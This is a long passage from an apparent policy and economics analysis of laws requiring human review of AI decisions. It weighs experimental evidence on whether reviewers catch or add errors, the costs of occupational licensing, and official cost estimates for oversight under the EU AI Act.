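The override duty looks cheapest at high volume because one overseer can watch all ten offices, but the overseer's hours stay the same only because each case gets less attention. The overseer has 58 seconds for each decision at 10,000 decisions a month, and fewer than six at 100,000. The AI Act's reference to automation bias suggests that its drafters had doubts about whether someone in that position would catch errors. An appeal gives the reviewer enough time and usually some new information, since the person affected explains what went wrong. But many people never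 appeal, either because they don't know that AI made a mistake or because they can't spare the time.

Most of California's new rules fall between these categories. Under SB 947, the reviewer has to find independent support for the system's recommendation but doesn't have to start the case again. SB 574 requires a fresh reading of the citations and only "reasonable steps" for the rest of the brief. Both focus most of the human effort where mistakes are likely or serious, so they require much less labour than a rule that makes someone redo everything.

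Small changes in wording can move a law to a different row of the table. If Arizona's rule covered approvals as well as refusals, review would take 2,500 hours instead of 150. If the AI Act required human approval of every high-risk decision, the cost of using AI in hiring or lending would rise with each application. A legislator who asks only for "a human in the loop" leaves open what a person must review or approve, and therefore what the rule will cost.

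### Who lobbied for and against

Unions were the main force behind California's employment bills. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored SB 947. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions campaigned for nine AI bills and said that Governor Newsom's decisions would affect their support for him if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two, both of which concerned health care workers.

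This is ordinary political pressure and doesn't show that the unions wanted economic rents. The person who reviews an automated dismissal under SB 947 will usually be a manager rather than a union member. The law gives workers some protection against unfair dismissal but reserves hardly any work for them. The school and university laws do guarantee that people will hold particular jobs, but parents may want a human teacher for reasons unrelated to teachers' pay.

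Employers led the opposition. The business group CalChamber, quoted by WilmerHale, argued that SB 947 had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The complaint serves employers' interests but is also partly correct, as the uncertainty over "primarily" shows. The California Hospital Association's *2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026) lists the hospitals as opposing SB 947, and as opposing SB 903 unless it was amended. It also says a Senate committee narrowed SB 947's limits on predicting workers' behaviour and changed its enforcement provisions, so the opposition seems to have had some effect.

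Therapists had a more direct interest in SB 903. The California Psychological Association co-sponsored the bill, which would have sent paid review work to licensed professionals and kept a cheap competitor out of their market. Therapists also treat people in crisis and can see how a chatbot might harm them, so they had both financial and safety reasons to support it. Padilla, the bill's author, argued that AI "cannot be the professional itself". Stopping companies from calling a chatbot a therapist would have had almost no downside for clients. But requiring a licensed therapist to approve therapeutic conversations could have left people who can't afford a therapist with no help.

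The law on lawyers fits the rent-seeking explanation less well, because it gives lawyers more work on each filing without excluding any more competitors. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* reports that both chambers passed the bill unanimously and that it turned existing guidance from the state's Judicial Council into law. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored California's insurance law. Most of its members send requests to insurers rather than review them, so they and their patients benefit when insurers refuse fewer requests.

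In Europe, businesses lobbied mainly for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. They argued that the rules were unclear and would make European firms less competitive. Civil-rights groups opposed reopening the law because people assessed by AI for jobs and loans would have to wait longer for protection. The companies got a 16-month delay for uses such as hiring and credit, which was most of what they wanted. They had an interest in lower costs, but they also had a reasonable practical argument, since the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late.

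## Whether human review of AI catches errors

Most of the laws in the previous section assume that human reviewers will find the mistakes in AI output. Reviewers find some, but they also overrule correct output, so the value of a review rule depends on the errors they remove minus the errors they add.

### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose software gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but spoils a share *s* of the cases the software got right. The review then lowers the error rate by:

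*ec* − (1 − *e*)*s*

If the software errs in 5% of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of them removes 20. If the same reviewer wrongly overrules 4% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 38 errors, and the total rises to 68. If the software erred in 20% of cases, this reviewer would remove 80 errors and add only 32. Review breaks even when the software's error rate is *s*/(*c* + *s*), where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrules. In this example, that rate is about 9%. A review that reduced errors when the legislature required it can therefore increase them as the software improves, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

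The formula counts all errors equally, but some are worse than others. If each of the 20 removed errors would have cost $5,000 and each of the 38 added ones costs $1,000, the review prevents a net $62,000 of harm even though it adds 18 more errors than it removes.

Skin doctors who saw an AI system's answers were still less accurate than the AI alone in an experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The 46 doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Compared with accepting every AI answer, the doctors' decisions removed 31 of the AI's 92 errors and added 67, leaving 128.

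At those rates, the doctors would have improved only a system that was wrong in more than about 24% of cases. The test was somewhat unfair to them because an exam question contains everything relevant, whereas in a clinic a doctor can examine the patient and may know things that nobody has entered into the software.

### Who is more accurate, the person or the AI

The same pattern appears across many kinds of task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them with AI that predates chatbots. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks that average down by which of the two was more accurate. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone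 when the person was more accurate, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People and AI working together now fall short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35 standard deviations. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, and they mix accuracy with other outcomes, such as speed and creative quality. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is different from having a person check everything the AI does.

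One reason for the shortfall is that people can give an AI's results too little weight, which the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. Rajpurkar, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 radiologists. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises a talk by Rajpurkar, the AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them. Because of this neglect, seeing the AI's results did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The results helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

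Doctors working with chatbots have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 hardly changed doctors' scores. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out disagreements, and found that it helped the seventy doctors who took part much more.

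| Experiment | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The three scores measure different things, so comparisons across rows mean little. In the second row, doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first. Neither score differed significantly from the AI's own, so a well-designed process can remove most of the loss. But the doctors did not clearly outperform the AI, which they would have to do for a rule requiring review to justify its cost.

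*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a newer model, GPT-5.4, in which 101 American doctors worked on cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Doctors with AI again wrote better treatment plans than doctors without it, but worse ones than the leading models wrote alone. They often left out the AI's good advice. Plans that combined all of the AI's suggestions with the doctors' own would have scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or the AI's. The doctors therefore knew useful things that the AI had missed, which is a reason to keep them involved.

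The AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested produced plans that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Omissions are hard to catch at sign-off because a reviewer can judge each item listed in a plan but has to think independently to notice that a test is missing.

### Why people accept wrong answers

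Automation bias is the opposite mistake to automation neglect, and the same reviewer can make both. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

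Training in the use of AI does not prevent doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Half of the doctors received ChatGPT advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and the rest received error-free advice. The first group scored 14 percentage points lower, but part of that gap comes from lacking correct advice on those three cases rather than from following the errors.

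Sources can make an AI's wrong answer more persuasive. In some cases in the skin-disease experiment, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. The numbers are small, but the large difference suggests that requiring AI systems to cite sources could make reviewers more likely to accept some errors while helping them with others.

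The evidence from pathology is more reassuring. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's result in 32 of 5,264 readings, or 0.6%. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions can strongly sway people, but their system was wrong much more often. An accurate system can do little total harm even if reviewers rarely resist its errors.

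Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If reviewing AI works similarly, better software lowers *c* as well as *e*, and the value of review falls faster than the error rate.

### Breast-cancer screening

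Breast screening provides the best field evidence, because programmes keep careful records and later diagnoses reveal some of the mistakes. German programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use an AI system. The system tagged some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist passed a scan it had classified as highly suspicious.

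Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists using AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women for further tests. The radiologists tended to use the AI for easier scans, so the researchers had to adjust the results statistically. Some of the researchers also worked for the AI's maker.

The study also shows what each side added when it checked the other.

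| Who checked whom | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists checking scans the AI had tagged normal | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |
| AI checking scans a radiologist had passed | 541 | 204 | Under 3 |

The human check covered 154,891 scans and found 20 cancers that the AI had missed. If two radiologists each spent the average of 39 seconds on a scan, the check took about 3,400 hours, or nearly 170 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. A programme with plenty of radiologists might still want the extra check, but one with a shortage could probably find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

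A Swedish trial called MASAI went further and removed some human readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard reading by two radiologists or to a process in which AI decided whether one or two should read the scan. In an earlier analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the AI process cut reading work by 44%.

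The main measure of harm was interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial results make it unlikely that AI increases interval cancers by more than 18%. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false alarms.

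MASAI comes close to properly testing what happens when the second radiologist is removed, and its results suggest that the second radiologist adds little. It does not test removing radiologists altogether, because a radiologist still read every scan.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined radiologists' use of AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists sometimes diagnosed clots that the AI had not flagged and sometimes dismissed clots that it had. Later scans were more likely to support the added diagnoses than the dismissals. A hospital could therefore ask for a second opinion only when a radiologist wants to dismiss a flagged clot.

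### Courts and public agencies

In law, a human reviewer may be less consistent than the AI. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a simulated war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, influenced the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent. If following precedent is the correct standard, a judge who reviewed GPT-4o's decisions would have added errors. But one simulated case is weak evidence about a court's whole workload, and some people want judges to soften the law when it produces a harsh result.

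Lawyers have repeatedly signed and filed court documents that cite cases invented by AI. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early incidents often said they had not known that AI could make things up, or had assumed that it worked like a legal database. They could have found the errors in minutes but did not know to look. These filings don't show how often review fails, because nobody counts the invented cases that lawyers remove before filing.

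Government agencies have relied on human oversight with little evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) concluded that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise. Green also argued that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and letting vendors and policymakers avoid responsibility. Polish job centres fit his description. From 2014 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100.

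A low override rate does not by itself prove that the clerks were careless, since an accurate algorithm would also need few corrections. Green's conclusion is also stronger than his evidence in one respect, because much of that evidence comes from laboratory tasks with older algorithms. That weakness remains, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most oversight research as either based on artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual. No study of courts or public agencies measures the errors that human review removes and adds as well as the breast-screening studies do.

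### Less time for each case

If AI raises the number of files in the earlier example from 32 a day to 320, either the backlog grows by 288 files a day or the reviewer spends 90 seconds on each file instead of 15 minutes. Employers usually notice a backlog before they notice careless checking, so reviewers are likely to speed up.

The time spent per case is informative only if one knows what the reviewer has to look at. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per rejected payment request is an extreme case. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans without a tag and 99 seconds on those that set off an alert. Sixteen seconds may be enough for a radiologist to look at a set of images, but it is too short to read a patient's medical history.

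Academic publishing shows what can happen when AI makes it easier to produce more material. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that in about one in 20 papers accepted at two leading computing conferences in 2025, human reviewers let through at least two references that AI had probably invented. At another conference, AI wrote an estimated 21% of the reviews in full. A rule that requires human review can therefore result in AI review under a person's name, which is less work for the reviewer and hard for others to detect.

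Frequent requests for approval also wear people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. They also argue that supervisors lose the skills to spot mistakes because they no longer do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. The same problem seems likely to apply to AI, though evidence on long-term loss of skill is still limited.

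### What makes review work

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) use four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention and a motive to do the job well. They asked small groups of experts to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds each. Many of the experts tried to check every answer, found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to concentrate on borderline marks and the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge.

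More time helps only if reviewers use it to look for the right things. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that listed an AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but their final judgments were not noticeably more accurate. An employer would have to measure accuracy, not just speed and satisfaction, to notice this.

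A reviewer's formal authority to override an algorithm has little effect if the employer punishes its use. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' nursing home stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said the algorithm was only a guide. A reviewer with a target like that has almost no room to disagree with the algorithm, however much time or expertise they have.

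Reviewers add most when they have information the AI lacks, or at least form their own view first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of using the same human judgments. In the usual method, a person sees the AI's advice and decides whether to change their answer. In the other, the person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who has seen neither answer settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer 34% of the time, whereas the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the two methods did about equally well. The second method requires another person for every disagreement.

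Human and AI judgements can easily lose their independence. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but found signs that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. People also tend to treat AI advice as new evidence when it rests on facts they have already used, a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect. For example, a doctor and an AI may both misread the same blurred scan, so their agreement offers little reassurance. Appeals can add new facts, which may help to explain why private Medicare plans reversed about 82% of the denials that people appealed in 2023, although people probably appealed the weakest denials.

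An employer can measure a reviewer's performance by planting errors. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. If an agency planted 100 errors among 5,000 cases and reviewers caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Planting known correct cases would measure how often reviewers spoil good output, which employers are more likely to overlook. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. The test overstates reviewers' performance if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

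Sending a person only the doubtful cases leaves more time for each. In the example with 320 files, suppose the most doubtful tenth contains 60% of the errors and a 15-minute review catches 80% of those, or 48% of all errors. A 90-second review of every file would take the same total time but would have to catch nearly half the errors to match that. Rajpurkar proposes something similar for radiology, with AI reading the cases it is confident about and doctors handling the rest.

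Letting software choose which cases people review works only if it is good at recognising when it may be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) stresses that oversight in public services depends both on which outputs reach reviewers and on how competent the reviewers are, though it did not test any reviewers. Reviewers would never see the mistakes the software made confidently, so someone should also check a random sample of the cases it passes.

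### Deterrence and blame

A reviewer who catches few errors might still make an organisation more careful. A doctor who could lose a licence has a reason to refuse to sign for a system that often fails, and a company that expects such refusals has a reason to test the system first. People harmed by a decision also have somebody to question and hold responsible. The accuracy experiments would not measure these benefits.

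How well human review deters careless use of AI depends on whether the reviewer can really refuse. Green argues that review can also encourage such use, because an agency may adopt a risky algorithm because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. A professional who can stop the whole system probably deters careless use, while a junior employee who approves cases one at a time probably gives managers an excuse for it.

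The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to that employee. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

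The Uber crash in Arizona is partly such a case. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also criticised the company's safety culture and found that its software did not account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Some of the blame was fair because the driver could have watched the road, but she could not have redesigned the software or made monitoring it less monotonous.

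A reviewer with six seconds per decision and no say over the software is a much better example of a moral crumple zone than a lawyer who files invented cases, because the lawyer chooses whether to use AI and can look up every case before signing. Punishing the reviewer would do little to prevent further errors, since the employer sets the pace and the developer controls the error rate. To keep somebody answerable for mistakes, a law could place most of the liability on the employer and the developer, and hold the reviewer responsible only for errors that a careful person could have caught in the time allowed.

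## Adding up the economic cost

A required human step costs something even if the reviewer never finds an error. Part of what buyers pay for it benefits nobody, and the rest is a transfer from one person to another. Economists disagree about how much of that transfer is also eventually wasted.

| Part of the bill | Loss or transfer | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's time | Loss, equal to what the time is worth in other work | Reviewers often do several jobs |
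| Higher prices | Transfer to licence holders, apart from the share that covers their time and training | Quality may change with the price |
| Services never bought | Loss | Nobody records them |
| Delay | Loss | Queues have many causes |
| Schooling and exams | Loss, except for training that improves the work | Some people would train anyway |
| Lobbying | Mostly loss, though a donation to a politician is a transfer | Much of it is unpaid time |
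| Innovation that does not happen | Loss | Nobody can observe a missing product |

The parts of the economic cost overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. The price of a review already covers the reviewer's time, and a licence holder may use the extra pay to repay the student loan that funded their training.

The main cost of entering a licensed occupation is the income lost during training. The average American licence requires 362 days of education, one exam and almost $300 in fees, according to *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026) from R Street, a think tank that favours free markets. A trainee who could have earned $30,000 in that time loses about 100 times as much in income as they pay in fees.

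Medicine gives an idea of the services that people wait for or never get. The United States has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yet its traditional medical schools had 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025, according to figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026). The gap in doctor numbers does not directly measure the cost, because American nurse practitioners and others do some of the work that doctors do elsewhere.

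### Does the extra pay count as a loss?

The economist Arnold Harberger gave the classic narrow measure of this cost in 1954. When a monopoly or a rule raises a price, some sales stop. If demand follows a straight line, the value lost is half the price rise times the fall in sales, which forms a triangle on a supply-and-demand diagram. Harberger left out the extra money that buyers pay on the remaining sales, which forms a rectangle, because the seller gains what the buyer loses. He estimated that monopoly in American manufacturing in the 1920s cost only about 0.1% of national income.

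Such triangles tend to be small. If a price rises by 10% and sales fall by 10%, the triangle is 0.5% of what buyers originally spent, while the rectangle is 9%.

Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that people spend real resources to win the transfer measured by the rectangle. He compared it with theft. A stolen television only changes hands, but theft also uses up the burglar's time and leads people to spend money on locks and police. Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent-seeking in a 1974 study of import licences. Where governments allocated licences by factory capacity, firms built capacity they didn't need. She estimated that the rents from India's controls equalled 7.3% of national income in 1964.

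The legal scholar Richard Posner went furthest, arguing in 1975 that if anyone can compete for a privilege, the contestants will together spend as much as it is worth, so the whole rectangle is a loss. His conclusion assumes that the spending produces nothing useful. A simple model that Tullock published later predicts a smaller loss. If *n* equal rivals compete for a rent *R*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, together they spend *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Two rivals spend half the rent, and ten spend 90%.

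The disagreement greatly affects the total. In the worked market with 100 licensed reviewers, the rule costs society $651,210 a day if the contest for the rent uses up none of it, and $1,336,010 if it uses up all of it. National estimates differ even more. A 2018 study for the Institute for Justice put the yearly cost of American licensing at about $6 billion when it counted only lost trades, and about $184 billion on a broader measure of misallocated resources. The study's figure of 1.8 million lost jobs also needs careful interpretation, since most people shut out of one occupation find work in another.

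Lobbying budgets are usually far smaller than the rents at stake, which supports Harberger's narrow measure. But people usually compete for a licensed profession's extra pay by spending a year or more qualifying, not by lobbying. Useless training wastes the rent as surely as lobbying would, while training that improves the work is at least partly a worthwhile investment. The choice between the narrow and the broad measure therefore depends on how much the training is worth to buyers.

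### What wages, hours and employment reveal

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022), Kleiner and Soltas estimated the economic cost of licensing without data on prices or quality. They studied occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. They used a government survey of 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018 to calculate the share of workers in each occupation and state who held a licence. They then compared each occupation with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state.

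Researchers found that licensing an occupation raises hourly pay by 15% and weekly hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by 29%. It also delays the start of work by about 1.1 years.

The fall in employment shows whether licensing leaves workers better or worse off. If higher pay made up for the cost of qualifying, as many people would enter the occupation as before. Far fewer do, so a licence must cost the typical entrant more than it returns. Kleiner and Soltas estimate workers' loss by dividing the fall in employment by a measure of how readily people switch occupations, which they take to be 3. A higher value means a smaller loss, because people who switch easily have good alternatives.

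Total spending on the occupation's work shows how buyers fare. Kleiner and Soltas assume that a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 3% if quality stays the same. A 15% rise should then have cut purchases by roughly 46%, but total hours of work fell by only about 21%. Buyers must therefore have valued something about the licensed work, and Kleiner and Soltas calculate that this extra value offset about 80% of the price increase.

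In percentages, with small approximations, the two calculations are:

Workers: −24.3 ÷ 3 = −8.1

Buyers: 0.6 × (15.4 + 3.2 − 24.3) ≈ −3.5

The terms in brackets are the changes in pay, hours and employment, and their sum is the change in total spending. The 0.6 combines the assumed response of buyers to prices with a much weaker response of working hours to pay. The published losses imply that employment fell by about 24%, less than the headline 29%. A 29% fall would make the total loss about 16% instead of 12%.

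The central estimate is a loss of about 12% of the occupation's surplus, which is the combined benefit that workers and buyers get from trading its services. Workers bear about 70% of the loss and buyers 30%. The statistical range for the total loss is about 1% to 22%, and the buyers' loss could easily be zero.

Higher wages repay only about 60% of what it costs workers to qualify. The average newcomer therefore earns no rent, and people who enter anyway presumably like the job. This supports Tullock's side of the argument, because the training costs newcomers more than they gain in pay. Established workers whom the law exempts from the training can still gain.

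I would not treat the 12% loss as settled. If a 1% price rise cuts purchases by only 1.5%, the extra value to buyers offsets just 23% of the price increase, and the total loss rises to 22%. But when Kleiner and Soltas made a stricter comparison, using only related occupations within the same state, they found that employment fell by 8%, which could be due to chance. With that figure, the same formulas would give an overall gain of about 2%. They find that workers lose in all their checks, but the effect on buyers is less certain.

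The estimate also excludes occupations that every state licenses, such as doctors and lawyers. Buyers seem to value licences more in occupations that more states license. Extending that pattern, Kleiner and Soltas calculate that a licence adds nothing to what buyers will pay in occupations that no state licenses, and about 50% in occupations that every state licenses. Licensing doctors would then probably be worth its cost, although applying a pattern found in occupations such as opticians to surgeons is a large extrapolation.

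The estimate also excludes benefits to third parties. To cancel the average loss, these would have to be worth about 9% of the price of the work for each year of required training, roughly as much as the benefit to buyers. Kleiner and Soltas consider that implausible for occupations like these. Benefits that large are hard to imagine for barbers, but less so for electricians, whose mistakes can cause fires that spread to neighbouring homes.

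### Whether buyers and patients benefit

Farronato and colleagues found that home-improvement customers respond more to reviews than to licences. They used data on more than a million requests for work on an online platform. Professionals uploaded proof of their licence, but the platform showed a badge only after verifying it, typically six days later. The length of the delay was effectively random, so any jump in hiring when the badge appeared would reflect how much customers valued it. Hiring did not change significantly when the badge appeared, but it rose immediately after a professional's first review.

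In a separate survey of recent customers, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired was licensed, and most of those had found out only when signing the contract. Some of the others may have assumed that everyone was licensed, in which case they would have learned nothing new from a badge.

Stricter licensing laws were associated with fewer bids and higher prices on the platform. Customers were no happier, judging by their ratings and how often they came back. Findings from other research are much more consistent on prices than on quality.

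Kleiner and Soltas could be right that buyers value licensed work even though customers ignore licences, because a strict law might improve everyone's work without making any one worker's licence informative. But they infer what buyers value from an assumption about how buyers respond to prices, whereas Farronato and colleagues observed real choices. For home repairs, the observed choices deserve more weight, except on hidden dangers that neither study could detect.

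Conversable Economist recommends Janna Johnson's review *Occupational Licensing in the United States*, in the Winter 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, as an overview of these trade-offs. Miron (2026) links to the review in *Freeing Workers to Work*, a post for the Cato Institute, when he writes that the evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. This is his summary, not Johnson's wording. It fits most of the studies that Farronato and colleagues list, in which stricter rules rarely improved quality, but it is too sweeping because licensing has sometimes saved lives.

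Midwifery is the best example. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began to license midwives at different times and in different ways. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used these differences to estimate that requiring a licence cut deaths among mothers by 7 to 8%. It may also have reduced infant deaths slightly.

In 1930 about 670 American mothers died for every 100,000 births, so a fall of 7.5% would have saved about 50 lives per 100,000. At the $13 million per life used earlier for train crews, that is worth about $6,500 a birth in today's money, far more than a licence could plausibly have added to a midwife's fee. The American rate is now about 19 deaths per 100,000 births, and the same percentage fall would be worth less than $200 a birth. A rule that was well worth its cost when the work was dangerous can stop being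 worth it once other improvements have made the work safe.

In a recent study of American births from 1989 to 2021, Kiser found that home births rose by 20 to 30% when states began licensing midwives who are not nurses. Kiser found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These laws gave mothers more choice of provider, so whether a new licence restricts supply depends on what the law allowed before.

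### Official estimates for human oversight of AI

The official figures for human review of AI cover only the direct cost of complying. The most detailed are in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while preparing the AI Act. The study estimates that human oversight costs €7,764 a year for each AI system: €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software and €864 for 27 hours of administration. Documenting the oversight and paying an outside body to assess it would add about €2,560.

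The five planned requirements together came to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the €170,000 that Renda and colleagues assumed it costs to develop an average system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act gave a similar estimate for oversight, about €5,000 to €8,000 a year for an organisation that uses a high-risk system.

The €7,764 estimate does not depend on how many cases the system handles. At the study's wage of €32 an hour, €6,400 buys 200 hours a year. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a month, that is six seconds per decision. Spending 15 minutes on each would cost €960,000 a year. The estimate may suit a law that requires someone able to override the system, but it would be far too low for one that requires a person to decide each case.

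Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how many existing systems lacked enough oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would accept, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems. The €7,764 figure also excludes the effects that some organisations had warned the Commission about. They said human involvement could delay fully automated products in Europe, slow down systems that must react quickly, and sometimes make results less accurate.

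The Europe-wide total was soon disputed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were 10% of AI systems, and many companies already met some of the requirements.

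CEPS was right about what the Act covers, although it was defending its own work. Using its 10% assumption, the original study estimated the cost in 2025 at €347 million to €726 million, at most a fifteenth of the think tank's figure. If oversight makes up the same share of this total as it does of the cost of a single system, it costs about €90 million to €190 million.

Later industry figures are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts annual operating costs at €300,000, including €100,000 for staff. The €300,000 covers more than oversight, and the association represents companies that would have to pay it. The debate over postponing the Act did not settle the cost either. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, complains in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that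 the Commission proposed its changes without clear evidence or an impact assessment. A staff working document did accompany the proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

All these figures for the Act are forecasts, because its duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. They also leave out what people lose when a useful system arrives late or never. The Center for Data Innovation says its total excludes forgone investment and slower productivity growth. Such losses could exceed the compliance costs. If a system would save a hospital €500,000 a year, a six-month delay would cost €250,000, about as much as 32 years of oversight at €7,764 a year.

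### Why licensing estimates don't carry over to AI

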